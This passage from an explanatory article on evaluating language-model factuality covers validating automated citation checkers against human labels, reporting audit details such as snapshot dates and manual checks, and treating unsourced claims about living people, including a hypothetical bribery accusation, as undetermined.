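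Agreement between models can also hide disagreement with people. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 examples. The two models agreed closely with each other but only moderately with the human labels, and their agreement with people varied by dataset. Some tests of checkers would not reveal this problem because models also supplied the answers treated as correct. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), for example, a council of six language models decided which citations counted as supported.

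Human labels are a better standard, but they also contain errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that mistakes and ambiguous cases in the labels can change which checker ranks highest. A checker's errors may also affect some tested models more than others, as *Verify with Caution* (2025) found for whole systems. Evaluators should therefore compare the checker's verdicts with human labels separately for each model they test.

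A contributor to Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* suggests starting with a first comparison of 20 supported and 20 unsupported examples, or preferably 50 of each. This is enough to expose a poor checker but not to measure a good one precisely. If a checker gets 45 of 50 unsupported examples right, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%.

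### What a published result should state

Readers need to know how old the reference is and how much of it somebody checked. The table shows what a report on the invented audit could include.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | English Wikipedia, 1 September 2026 |
| Age of articles | 88 of the 100 existed before November 2022 |
| Age of supporting text | Newer sentences supported 490 of 5,530 accepted claims |
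| Checks against original sources | People opened the sources for those 490 claims and 200 older ones, or 12% of all accepted claims |
| Result of the checks | 3 of 100 articles failed, with 80 doubtful claims |
| Scores | A 80.0% and B 78.0%, or 79.6% and 77.9% without the doubtful claims |
| Automatic checker | None |

If a program checked the claims, the report should give the model, its version, its instructions and how often it agreed with people. Goo and colleagues argue that without this information, rates of unsupported citations cannot be compared across papers. The report should also give the number of undetermined claims.

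Evaluators should also score the same answers twice, once against the current articles and once against the October 2022 versions, and publish both scores. Both scores should leave out people who had no article in October 2022 and claims about later events. If model A leads by two points both times, machine-written text in the newer versions does not explain its lead. If the lead disappears against the older versions, the newer text contributed to it, but perhaps only by adding true facts that A's answers include. The auditor would have to check the sentences that caused the difference.

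### Claims about living people

Suppose Edda Korvald is alive and a model writes that she resigned from a public post over a bribe. Her Wikipedia article says the same without a source. A FActScore-style test would mark the claim as supported, but the match shows only that somebody added the sentence to the article and nobody has removed it. An evaluator should not report such a claim as verified.

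Under Wikipedia's rules, editors should have deleted the bribery claim, so they probably missed it. Counting it as verified would reward a model for repeating an accusation that should not have been in the article. The evaluator should look for a citation elsewhere in the article and then for independent sources. If the evaluator finds neither, the right verdict is "cannot be determined", because a missing source does not prove that the claim is false.

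Applying this rule to every claim would leave many ordinary facts undetermined, since editors need not cite a school or a profession that nobody disputes. An evaluator can address this by reporting both the share of claims that agree with the article and the share that an original source confirms. Software can help find the sentences to check. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) describes an open-source system, tested on ten language editions, that assesses which statements need a citation. The system is intended first for people outside Wikipedia who reuse its articles.

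The published audit should give the number of false claims about living people without repeating the claims alongside those people's names. An auditor who finds a false claim can remove it from the live article, but it will remain in the snapshot. Anyone who reuses that snapshot will need a list of the affected sentences, which the auditor can share privately.
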